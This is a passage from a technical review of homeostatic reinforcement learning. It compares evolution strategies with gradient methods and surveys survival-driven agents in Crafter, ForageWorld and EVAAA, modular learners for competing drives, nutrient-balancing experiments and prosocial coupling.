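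Learning by gradients can adjust all 35,000 of an animal's parameters even though its two nutrient levels don't provide a separate signal for each one. It also lets the learner build on partial successes, which the homeostat couldn't do.

### From hand-written rewards to Yoshida's general agent

Researchers gave learning agents survival tasks well before anyone derived a reward from survival, and Yoshida lists several examples. In a 1992 simulation study, Lin compared several reinforcement-learning architectures on a complex survival task in which the latest observation didn't contain all the relevant information. Ogata and Sugano's robot monitored its own motor temperature and battery level and learned to avoid undesirable stimuli. Doya and Uchibe's Cyber Rodents, described in 2005, recharged by touching battery packs, and wireless links let their control algorithms evolve in software while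 the robots were running. Researchers were therefore already using learning and parameter search together, but nearly all these projects relied on the hand-written rewards that Yoshida objected to.

In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida replaced the homeostat's random search with reinforcement learning on the survival-probability reward, using purpose-built agent architectures. With this one reward, the agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their essential variables in several environments, including ones with visual stimuli.

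Visual input is the real advance over the grid, but the result is harder to interpret as evidence about the homeostat's failure. Yoshida changed both the search and the feedback. The survival-probability reward varies smoothly with danger, while the homeostat's relay was either open or closed. A parameter search could have used the same smooth reward.

### Where gradients struggle

Long delays make the gradient estimates noisy. A policy gradient explores by varying actions at random. A ten-second walk to water contains 1,600 of these variations, one for each joint at each decision, and all of them share credit for the drink, though most had nothing to do with it. Averaging over many walks removes the noise slowly. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, which found that exploring through actions takes an amount of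 computation that grows with the fourth power of the delay, so doubling the delay multiplies it by sixteen. For exploring through parameters, the amount grows with the square of their number. On that analysis, parameter search is better suited to long delays, and policy gradients to large networks. Value functions and discounting shorten the effective delay, but the learner must then rely on a prediction or ignore the distant future.

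A gradient also describes only the effects of small changes. A four-legged animal might learn to lie still, which saves effort and avoids falls. Slightly stronger torques would make it twitch, which uses energy and brings no food, so every small change looks worse, even though a coordinated walk would be far better. The animal is at a local optimum, and random actions may get it out but aren't guaranteed to.

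Learning by gradients also takes a lot of experience. The four-legged animal's 150 million training steps would take 87 days of continuous movement in real time, and it would have to die and start again many times, which is practical only in a simulator.

### Parameter search on a larger scale

Evolution strategies are a form of parameter search that puts every trial to use. The algorithm makes $N$ copies of the current network, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all the parameters of each, and scores every copy. It then moves the original by

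$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $Z_n$ is the copy's score relative to the population's average, in standard deviations. Copies that did well pull the network towards their noise and copies that did badly push it away. Bad copies are as useful as good ones, which wasn't true of the homeostat's failures.

This has the same form as the policy-gradient formula. Both weight random variations by how well they turned out, but policy gradients vary the actions, while evolution strategies vary the parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, the expected update approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters $d$ grows, provided the noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. So an evolution strategy follows a gradient without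 backpropagation.

Salimans and colleagues showed in 2017 that evolution strategies could train deep networks on control tasks and games about as well as reinforcement learning, though the method needed more experience. Other work from that period trained networks with about three million parameters using evolution strategies, and four million using a genetic algorithm with only mutation. These networks are around a hundred times the size of the four-legged animal's.

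The recent results are on large language models, which are networks already trained on huge amounts of text. Qiu and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of seven such models, with up to eight billion parameters each, on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They used only 30 copies per update. With the same number of trials for each method, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question instead of using a value network.

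The size of that lead is in doubt. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the two approaches within three or four points of each other, with GRPO ahead in all but one comparison. It also reports that evolution strategies damaged abilities the models already had. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that this damage is inherent to the method. It reports that other abilities largely survived under suitable settings, and argues that overfitting to the training examples better explains the earlier losses. Parameter search still seems able to roughly match gradient methods on this kind of task, at a scale that looked infeasible a few years ago.

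That 30 copies are enough is surprising. If scores are free of noise, the share of an update that points along the true gradient is about $\sqrt{N/(N+d)}$ for $N$ copies and $d$ parameters. With 30 copies, that is 3% for 35,000 parameters and less than 0.01% for seven billion, so almost all of the step is perpendicular to the true gradient. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) uses similar geometry to argue that random changes to a large network nearly always do more harm than good, and that telling a tiny improvement from noise takes an enormous number of trials, which makes the method impractical for a billion-parameter model.

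According to the work that *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reviews, the fine-tuning landscape of a language model curves in only a few directions, so most sideways steps change nothing. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) adds that a larger population only reduces noise in the update. In its experiments, the improvement per update rose with population size and then levelled off, and 30 copies can be enough to reach the plateau. The update can still be useful when every copy is worse than the original. If the original scores 50 and two copies with opposite noise score 46 and 44, the update moves towards the copy that scored 46.

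The type of reward also affects how many copies training needs. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that even one pair of opposite copies provides some information when the reward varies smoothly. With a yes-or-no reward, training fails below a threshold population because none of the copies shows which direction to move. If one pair in a hundred is informative, training needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one informative pair. Ashby's relay gave a yes-or-no signal, and his machine tried one setting at a time.

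### How much of the old limit was blindness

Even random changes to a model's weights can work if the model is already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to trained language models thousands of times, kept the 50 best copies and combined their answers by vote, without any successive updates. On models of up to eight billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies given the same amount of computation. The gains were partly superficial. On one set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points came from correcting the format of answers and 12.3 from correcting the answers themselves.

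Gan and Isola measured solution density, the probability that a random change to the weights improves the score by at least a given margin. This is close to the stable fraction $p$ that determined the length of the homeostat's search, but $p$ collapsed with size, while solution density rises with model size around networks that have already been trained. When they started from untrained networks, the results of random guessing stayed near zero at every size. In a small experiment on predicting curves, random guessing worked after the network had been trained on many kinds of curve. It failed without training, and small changes to the weights then hardly altered the network's predictions.

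Earlier training seems to have already given the models these abilities. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding one vector per layer that stayed the same for every input. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as with a standard method that had roughly a hundred times as many trainable parameters. Searching for such a vector is much easier than learning to walk. These results are therefore weak evidence about agents that start from random weights, as homeostatic agents generally do.

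For such agents, the better evidence comes from networks trained from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per update. With the most copies, the model predicted text slightly better than a network of a different design trained by backpropagation, but its training used about 180 times as much computing time. They also trained networks from scratch on 16 control tasks. Their form of noise, which requires less computation, matched or outperformed the 2017 method on 14 of them.

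The homeostat, then, was limited mostly because it learned nothing from settings that failed. Combining graded scores into a direction for changing the parameters removes that limit without backpropagation, and such a search can easily handle a network of 35,000 parameters. But it still has to try out each variation before it can learn from it. If each of 30 copies of the four-legged animal lived a full life of 60,000 steps, one update would take 1.8 million steps, and 83 updates would use up the animal's whole training budget. With 10,000 copies, a single update would take four times that budget. Shorter trials would use fewer steps but would miss consequences that arrive late, such as running out of water.

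## What deep homeostatic agents have learned to do

Researchers have trained homeostatic agents in settings ranging from an empty square with two resources to a physical robot. The simplest settings are useful for testing the mathematics, and the harder ones show how much behaviour a reward for internal stability can produce.

### A body that changes at rest

In Keramati and Gutkin's original theory, an agent's internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reached its set point could stop acting for good. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, made the internal state keep changing while the agent rests. They also made time continuous. The original theory discounts rewards by the number of actions rather than by elapsed time, so a long sleep and a single footstep reduce the value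 of later rewards equally.

Their agent tries to minimise $J$, its total discounted drive over the rest of its life. The lowest achievable total, $J^*$, satisfies a form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

$$-\ln(\gamma)\,J^*(\zeta)=\min_a\left[d(\zeta)+\frac{\partial J^*}{\partial\zeta}\cdot f(\zeta,a)\right]$$

Here $\zeta$ is the state of the agent and its surroundings, $d$ is the drive, and $f(\zeta,a)$ is how fast the state changes under action $a$, so the last term is the rate at which $J^*$ changes. Multiplying $J^*$ by $-\ln(\gamma)$ converts the total into a weighted average of future drive. Under the best action, this average equals the present drive plus the rate at which the agent's prospects are getting worse, which is negative when they are improving.

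Suppose an agent with a drive of 1 is ten seconds' walk from food, and eating removes the drive permanently. With $\gamma=0.9$ per second, $J^*$ is 6.18 and the weighted average is 0.65. Walking towards the food leaves the drive at 1 until the agent arrives, but it lowers $J^*$ by 0.35 per second, so the expression in brackets is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Standing still would give 1, and walking away would give 1.35. Under this equation, the agent has a reason to take each step towards the food, although its hunger doesn't ease on the way.

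The agent is given its drive function but has to learn $f$ and $J^*$, each with a neural network. It usually takes the action with the lowest predicted value in the brackets, and sometimes acts at random to explore. After each step, gradient descent reduces the error in the first network's prediction of the next state and the mismatch between the two sides of the equation. Laurencon and colleagues avoided Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, because it is unreliable when time steps are very short. A fraction of a second spent on the wrong action makes hardly any difference to a lifetime's total, so the estimates for different actions become almost equal.

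The 2021 experiment put an agent in a closed two-dimensional area with four hidden resources, one for each internal variable it had to regulate. The supplies were unlimited and never moved. The agent could walk, run, turn, consume and sleep. Muscle fatigue stopped it from running and eventually from walking, and lack of sleep could leave it able only to sleep. After training, the predicted deviation was lowest near whichever resource the agent lacked, so it had learned where to meet each need.

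*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* trained an agent for up to 14,000 iterations to keep its internal levels of two resources at set points of 1 and 2. About 30% of the agent's actions were exploratory. The levels started low and fell below zero while the agent searched. After about 3,000 iterations neither level fell below 1, and by 14,000 the agent walked directly to the resources when it needed them.

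The researchers describe both studies as proofs of concept. The longer run is less than a ten-thousandth as long as the four-legged animal's training, and neither study compares the agent with another learner. The agent knows its own coordinates and has a ready-made action for going to a nearby resource, so it mainly has to remember a few fixed places. It also stays alive when the amount of a resource in its body falls below zero. If reaching zero had been lethal, the agent in the 2024 experiment would have died before it learned to feed itself.

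### Walking and seeing

Laurencon's agents walk by choosing a single action, whereas an animal has to coordinate its joints. Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi gave their agents continuous motor commands in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (*Neural Networks*, 2024). The agents sensed the outside world (exteroception), their body's posture and movement (proprioception), and their body's internal state (interoception). The reward was drive reduction, which had performed best in the group's 2021 comparison.

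In two purpose-built test environments, the trained agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state. Another version processed visual input with a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image. The parts of the image that most influenced this agent were related to its survival.

Yoshida and colleagues describe the whole-body movement as a side effect of regulation. Food is out of reach, so an agent must learn to move to restore its reserves. The four-legged agent learned to walk this way, without a reward for distance covered.

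According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Yoshida's group found in 2021 that simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. An agent therefore needs the homeostatic reward to learn to change what it eats as its needs change, but probably not to learn to walk, since a food reward also gives it a reason to walk.

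The reward in that work wasn't purely homeostatic either, because it included a penalty based on proprioception. That penalty may explain part of the gait, as the penalties for tilting and effort may for the four-legged animal. Without such a penalty, an agent might still reach its food, but by flailing or rolling.

Vision creates a different problem because the internal signals become a tiny part of the input. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while an agent with two needs may have only two interoceptive readings. Yet those readings determine whether the food in the picture is worth approaching. To help the policy choose behaviour that suited the body's state, Yoshida and colleagues in 2023 added an attention mechanism, which changes how strongly a network responds to different inputs.

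### Survival in Crafter

The next, harder environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that demands several kinds of skill. Hafner introduced it as a test for reinforcement learning in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Its maps are randomly generated, and the player has levels of health, food, water and energy. The player has to find food and water, sleep, and defend itself against monsters, and can also gather materials and make tools. The game lists 22 achievements, from drinking water to mining a diamond. The standard reward is one point for each achievement the first time it occurs in an episode, with small adjustments for changes in health.

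*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to the game. A single agent learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters while trying to keep its internal state steady.

Shelter-building is the most impressive of these behaviors because its benefit is so indirect. If the agent builds with stone, it first has to collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and mine the stone. None of these steps feeds the agent, and the shelter helps only later, when it keeps monsters away while the agent sleeps. To learn this from a homeostatic reward, the agent has to credit the stones it placed earlier for the health it didn't lose later.

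Agents trained on the achievements themselves provide a natural comparison, but Crafter's usual score isn't a good measure of survival. It combines the success rates for all 22 achievements:

$$S=\exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$. The formula rewards breadth. Only four achievements directly restore an internal level: drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant, and waking up after sleep. An agent that managed these four in every episode and nothing else would score 1.3%, even if it lived to the end every time.

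When the game was released, random play scored 1.6%, PPO 4.6%, the best learning agent 10.0% and human experts 50.5%. The learning agents had trained for a million steps. Our hypothetical survivor would therefore rank below random play. An agent that always drank, ate a cow, slept, killed a zombie and completed the five steps needed to place a stone would score 5.6%. Both hypothetical scores illustrate the scoring rule and aren't measurements of the homeostatic agent.

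Agents trained on achievements have since improved. *An Investigation into the Open World Survival Game Crafter* found that simple agents with well-chosen settings outperformed all earlier ones, and that even networks without memory could unlock almost all the achievements. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the game to run up to 250 times faster. This let them train PPO for a billion steps, after which it averaged 90% of the maximum reward.

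That is a far broader set of abilities than the homeostatic agent has demonstrated. But the two kinds of agent have different aims, and collecting a diamond doesn't reduce hunger. A fairer test would compare how long they survive and how well they regulate their internal levels after the same amount of training. Achievement-trained agents could also do well on that test, because an agent that dies early can't unlock the remaining achievements.

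### Foraging in a larger world

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld on top of Craftax and studied its agents much as biologists study animals. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 area at a time. Cows start at fixed places, wander, and become scarce when the agent eats them. Lakes never run dry. Predators sometimes appear near food and chase an agent they can see. The layout changes between episodes.

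The agent's health, food, drink and energy determine its reward:

$$r_t=0.1\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{4}\operatorname{sign}(h_i-5)\right)$$

Each of the four levels contributes +1 if it is above 5, about half its maximum, and −1 if it is below. The reward is 0.5 when all four are above 5. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only in that case, but their formula also gives a positive reward when one level is too low (0.3) or two are (0.1).

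This reward differs from both drive reduction and survival probability. An agent whose food is at 6 gets the same reward as one whose food is at 9, so the reward doesn't encourage eating as much as possible, although a reserve still helps the agent stay above the threshold. Below the threshold, the reward is the same for a mild shortage as for near-starvation. When three levels are too low, the agent loses 0.1 per step. Like an agent penalised for its drive, it may then get more total reward by dying if it can't recover.

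The researchers used PPO with a recurrent network of 512 units, so the agent could remember places it could no longer see. They trained five agents for each main comparison. Networks with no memory or with only 64 recurrent units performed much worse.

Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 PPO iterations, they abruptly began to travel further, balance food against water more carefully and make many more tools. Their defence against predators improved gradually. The reward curve showed only part of this change, which supports the researchers' argument for studying behaviour directly.

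When the researchers froze the trained networks and put the agents in new arenas, the agents explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. They ate about once every 95 steps and slept for about a quarter of the time. When returning, they favoured patches they had visited recently, patches where they had seen more cows, and patches where they had eaten less often, and they avoided patches where they had met more predators. These choices are good evidence that the agents used memory, because walking to the nearest visible food wouldn't produce them.

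Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further and describe the behaviour as planning without an explicit model of the world. They could estimate an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future from the state of its recurrent network. But they had trained the network to predict the agent's current position relative to the start, as well as to maximise the survival reward. When they removed the prediction objective, the position estimates fell to chance and the agents performed worse in large arenas. The agents evidently didn't learn a usable sense of location from the survival reward alone.

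The way the agents weighed food against danger when they chose a patch is stronger evidence of something like planning than the fact that their future positions can be predicted. Even with the extra objective, an agent's path could be fairly predictable just because it habitually walks in loops.

In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) hypothesize that a recurrent network trained to preserve its own homeostasis could develop curiosity and an internal model of the world without a separate reward for either. ForageWorld supports the part about memory-guided exploration, but its agents needed explicit training on position to represent where they were.

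### Three dimensions and a physical robot

*EVAAA*, a platform presented in 2025, places agents in a three-dimensional world where they survive by regulating satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage. They see through a first-person camera, smell nearby resources, and sense heat and collisions. The reward is the reduction in squared deviation from the set points, and this definition stays the same as the worlds become harder. The agent has five actions, including moving forward and eating, so it doesn't have to learn to control joints.

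The first level contains food and water in an open field. Later levels add obstacles and walls, then a patrolling predator and a cycle of day and night. PPO and DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, could survive reliably only in the easiest level. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, survived longest at every level, but its performance also dropped sharply in the harder ones. Eight people who tried the separate test tasks succeeded almost every time and did much better than any of the agents.

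Training through levels of increasing difficulty worked better than starting in a complex world, so a homeostatic reward is not enough on its own. An agent that can't find food at the start learns little except which sensor readings accompany starvation, and an easier world gives it successes to learn from.

*Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, a 2024 preprint by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, moved homeostatic reinforcement learning from simulation to hardware. Yoshida and colleagues cite it as evidence that the method can work as a source of motivation in real-world systems, which have to cope with noisy sensors and imperfect motors that simulators often simplify.

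The robot demonstration supports the claim that a homeostatic controller can work outside a simulator, but it isn't evidence that a robot can learn all its survival skills from scratch while in use. Researchers can train a policy in a simulator and copy its parameters to the robot, which then only has to run it. Learning everything on the robot would be much harder, because it could take months of movement and nobody can reset a real robot after a bad fall.

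### What "emergent" establishes

Researchers in this field often call walking, foraging and shelter-building emergent because the reward function has no terms for them. The label is accurate in that sense, but it doesn't show how much the homeostatic reward contributed. Agents might learn the same behaviour in the same world with a different reward, or learn none of it in another world even with the homeostatic one.

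Shelter-building in Crafter is an example of the first possibility. Agents trained on the game's standard reward have also built houses, tunnels and bridges. Players need to sleep, and monsters attack them while they do, so an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to build shelter. Removing the monsters while keeping the homeostatic reward would show how much of the building depends on them.

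Foraging trips also depend on the world. In the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, Walsman and colleagues let agents evolve in worlds of different sizes. Where food was far from water, agents with better sensors reliably evolved to travel long distances between them. The size of the world mattered as much as the sensors. The agents evolved this behavior rather than learning it from a drive-reduction reward.

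*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control (2025)* kept the objective homeostatic and studied how the environment affected the best behaviour. Its agents minimised a combined penalty for internal deviations and movement. When resources were sparse, they planned ahead by stocking up. An agent with food always beside it would not need to do this, however carefully it regulated its energy, so the behaviour depended on both the agent's need and its distance from food.

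The four-legged animal still solved a hard control problem when it learned to coordinate its movements. A designer may know that an animal must walk to reach food without knowing which torques will make it walk, and the gradient method has to find them. But it is less surprising that the animal learns to walk, because the designer gave it legs and put food beyond its reach.

The most distinctive effect of a homeostatic reward is that an agent acts differently in the same scene when its internal needs differ. This behaviour is better evidence for homeostatic learning than the number of skills the agent acquires.

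Helping another agent requires a further change to the reward. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior (2025)*, agents learned to regulate themselves alongside a partner. In one condition an agent could observe its partner's internal state, and in another the partner's state directly affected its own. Agents helped only in the second condition, because seeing a partner's distress gave them no reason to relieve it unless that distress also increased their own drive.

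## Handling several needs at once

Most of the homeostatic agents described so far have one to four needs, far fewer than an animal has. With 20 levels per need, as in Yoshida's grid, four needs give 160,000 combinations and ten give about ten trillion. According to *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, the computation that standard reinforcement learning requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A neural network still has to learn from experience how the needs interact, even though it doesn't store each combination separately.

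Needs interact even when the drive function simply adds them up. An animal that walks to food gets thirstier on the way, so the value of the food depends on how much water the animal has left and where it can next drink. The food's value also depends on every other reserve that the trip uses up.

A combined reward also doesn't show which need an action served. With the sum of squared deviations, an animal that is 0.2 short of water gets a reward of 0.03 for a drink. It would get the same reward for a meal worth 0.11 if it lost 0.08 by overheating while eating. The network needs many such experiences to learn to separate the benefit of the meal from the harm of the heat.

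### One reward, shifting weights or separate learners

Most deep homeostatic agents use a single network trained on one combined drive, as Keramati and Gutkin proposed. The drive function fixes how conflicting needs are weighed against each other before training begins.

Alternatively, the designer can give each need its own reward, with weights that change over time. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) represented a robot's goals as a set of drives, kept the drives at comparable levels, and let their priorities adapt during the robot's lifetime. Existing methods for balancing several reward functions can use the resulting rewards. In *An Anti-Hebbian Learning Rule to Represent Drive Motivations for Reinforcement Learning*, Kompella, Kazerounian and Schmidhuber instead scaled each incoming stimulus by how strongly it satisfies the currently active drive.

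*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that weights that shift with context can be treated as part of the state, which leaves a single reward function. But it still objects to single rewards, because it regards each need as a constraint to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise, and argues that such needs are hard to reduce to one number. A weighted sum lets plenty of food make up for a lack of water, which is impossible in a body. A drive that rises steeply near the lethal limits makes such trade-offs rarer but doesn't rule them out.

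Separate learners postpone the conflict until the agent has to act. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from several simpler ones, each with its own reward. Every learner supplies a Q-value for each available action, which is its estimate of the discounted return if the agent takes that action next. An arbitrator adds the Q-values and picks the action with the highest total:

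$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s_t,a)$$

Suppose the energy-and-water animal is again 0.6 short of energy and 0.2 short of water, so a meal is worth 0.11 and a drink 0.03. Food lies one step to its left and water one step to its right. With $\gamma=0.9$, and counting only the first meal and the first drink, the learners supply these values:

| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
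| Go left, to the food | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.134 |
| Wait | 0.099 | 0.027 | 0.126 |
| Go right, to the water | 0.089 | 0.030 | 0.119 |

The food and water learners assign their highest values to different actions. Choosing the wrong action would reduce the expected value by 0.021 for the food learner but only 0.006 for the water learner, so the animal goes left, the food learner's highest-valued action. Counting one vote for each learner's highest-valued action would have produced a tie.

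### One network against four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a combined drive with separate learners in a grid world with four resources. Each resource was concentrated around a different corner and never ran out. The agent saw only its four internal levels and the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, and it absorbed whatever was in the cell it moved to. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had to learn within a single run of 30,000 steps.

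The agent started in the middle of the grid, where it could detect almost nothing because each resource fades nearly to zero within a few cells of its centre, so it had to explore to find all four. Keeping the levels steady afterwards was much easier. A tour of the corners takes about 40 steps and lowers each level by 0.16, roughly the amount that one step at the centre of a patch restores.

The single-network agent was a deep Q-network that was rewarded for reducing the combined drive. The modular agent had four smaller Q-networks and acted on the sum of their values. Each smaller network had the same inputs as the single network but was rewarded only for its own level. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total. Dulberg and colleagues tuned the settings for the single network and reused them for the modular agent, which if anything favoured the single network.

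Both agents began by acting at random and gradually reduced the share of random actions to 1%. The researchers varied the length of this reduction from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better when the reduction took longer, while the modular agent did about equally well at any length. With almost no random action, the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one learner pursues its own need, the others explore. For example, when the agent goes to the water corner to drink, the learner responsible for food gains experience of a place it had no reason to visit. The modular agent also learned faster. In a comparison averaged over 50 runs, it held its levels steady sooner than the single network, which overshot the set points before settling.

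Halfway through those runs, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value the networks had never been exposed to, and kept it there whatever the agent did. The modular agent kept regulating the other three levels, while the single network lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

Part of that difference probably comes from the reward formula. The combined drive was the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations. If three levels are each 1 unit off and the fourth is on target, correcting one of the three gives a reward of √3 − √2 ≈ 0.32. If the fourth is stuck 15 units too high, the same correction gives only 0.002, because 15⁴ = 50,625 dominates the sum. In the modular agent, each learner still gets a reward of 1 for correcting its own level. A single network trained on the plain sum of squares would also get 1, so testing one would show how much of the robustness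 is due to modularity. Some of the robustness does come from the modular agent itself, since all four of its networks received the unfamiliar reading and still worked.

The group extended the comparison to a variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The modular agents again explored without imposed randomness, and they coped with changing environments. They also kept regulating themselves well as the number of needs increased, the most important result for scaling. Based on supporting analysis, the group attributed the last two advantages to the exploration and to more efficient representations inside the networks.

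Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, divided a controller by function rather than by need, with separate parts for heading, memory and movement. Four local controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring, each proposed a movement, and a learned arbiter weighted the proposals. The agent had to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Over six training runs, the modular controller averaged a return of −2,799, compared with −3,778 for a single recurrent network of similar size and −4,728 for one without memory.

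This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the modular controller's results varied more between runs than the other two controllers' results, and all three performed badly. The hand-written reward gave 10 points for reaching food and a penalty of at least 25 for every step close to the predator, so an agent that reached the food safely would have scored close to +10.

### When the sum is wrong

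Russell and Zimdars identified a flaw in adding the values of separate Q-learners. Each Q-learner's estimate assumes that, after the next action, the agent will always do what is best for that learner, but an agent with several learners often won't.

The animal between food and water can have only one of them if a gate shuts behind it whichever way it goes. Going left is then worth 0.11 in total and going right 0.03. Waiting still scores 0.099 + 0.027 = 0.126, because each learner computes its estimate as if the animal will go toward that learner's goal at the next step. The animal therefore keeps waiting, which is best for neither need, and gets neither food nor water.

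Dulberg's experiment was unlikely to reveal this flaw. Its agents could always go back for a resource they had passed up, and they used a discount factor of 0.5. At that discount, waiting at the gates would score only 0.07, so the animal would eat.

Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, direct the objection at Dulberg's method. In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row and can collect two kinds of juice, which count equally. Going left first leads to the most of one juice, and going right to the most of the other. The best achievable return is 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right, but the summed Q-values are 5 for both. An agent that chooses at random between equally valued actions therefore takes the worse path half the time. The overestimate arises because

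$$\max_a\bigl[Q_1(s,a)+Q_2(s,a)\bigr]\;\le\;\max_aQ_1(s,a)+\max_aQ_2(s,a)$$

The left-hand side is the best total from one shared action, while the right-hand side lets each learner have its own favourite.

Russell and Zimdars's remedy is for every learner to use Sarsa, as Yoshida's agent in the 3 × 3 grid did. Each learner's estimates then reflect what the whole agent actually does next, and the agent reaches the best overall policy. At the gates, both learners' values for waiting would fall, because waiting only led to more waiting.

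Mahajan and Seymour reply that Sarsa becomes unreliable when priorities shift. While the agent pursues one juice, its estimates for the other come to reflect a policy that neglects that juice, so they are wrong when the priorities switch back. A homeostatic agent can sense its needs, so it could learn separate values for when it is hungry and when it is thirsty. That should weaken the objection, but the agent would then have to learn values for every combination of needs.

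Mahajan and Seymour's solution is soft Q-learning, which penalises departures from a default policy and replaces the value of the single best next action with a smoothed value over all actions. They show that separately learned values then combine correctly if the rewards are combined with a similar smooth maximum. Homeostatic rewards are more often added, but Mahajan and Seymour report that an additive version of their method also outperformed ordinary summed Q-learning.

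Soft Q-learning also collected more reward than the other methods tested in a four-room grid with three goals, where the goal that mattered changed every 1,000 episodes. Ordinary summed Q-learning needed a schedule for reducing its random actions to get the most benefit, so the modular agent's insensitivity to exploration in Dulberg's grid may not carry over to other tasks.

### Two nutrients and a fixed diet

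Yoshida and colleagues used a four-legged agent to test how well a single network with a combined drive can balance two needs. They compared its behaviour with findings from nutritional geometry, a branch of biology that measures how much of each nutrient an animal eats over a long period. When an animal can choose between foods, its total intake of each nutrient approaches a target. If it gets only one food with the wrong mixture, it can't reach the target for both nutrients and has to compromise.

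Suppose the target is 10 units each of red and blue nutrient, and the only food contains twice as much red as blue. Biologists distinguish three rules of compromise, all of which they have observed in locusts:

| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 6 | As near the target as this food allows |
| Equal distance | 13.3 | 6.7 | The excess of red equals the shortage of blue |
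| No interaction | 20 | 10 | Blue is on target and red is ignored |

Yoshida and colleagues trained animals with the same reward but different metabolisms. In one metabolism, the two nutrients declined independently. In another, an excess of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other. In the last, the red level never changed. After training, the researchers froze the networks and gave every food ball the same nutrient mixture, without changing the balls' colours. They tested mixtures from 20% to 80% red, running 20 tests of 8,000 steps on each.

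The three metabolisms produced the three rules. The match is partly built in, since an animal whose red level never changes has no reason to regulate red, and a drive based on squared distance favours the closest point. The network still had to learn to produce these long-term totals by moving eight joints. When the nutrients were independent, the network did less well on red-rich food. Animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls, which had supplied blue in training but now contained mostly red.

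The researchers then kept the independent metabolism and gave blue up to 16 times as much weight as red in the drive. As this ratio rose, the animals regulated red less closely and their behaviour moved from the closest-distance rule towards no interaction. A designer can therefore set the weights to choose how an agent compromises.

But a low weight doesn't make a need less lethal. On food that is 80% red, an animal that held its blue level exactly steady would gain 0.06 of red every 133 steps and die of the excess after about 2,200 steps, or less than two minutes. Some of the weighted animals did die early. Yoshida and colleagues averaged the results over the survivors and left out mixtures on which too few survived, so the curves show how the surviving animals compromised.

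### When the need belongs to another agent

Agents in the 2025 coupling experiments helped a partner only when its distress raised their own drive. In the simplest experiment of Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an agent called the Possessor could either eat food or pass it to a Partner that had no other way to get any. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy had a 10% chance of dropping at each step unless the agent ate, and the episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps. Yoshida and Man coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

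$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

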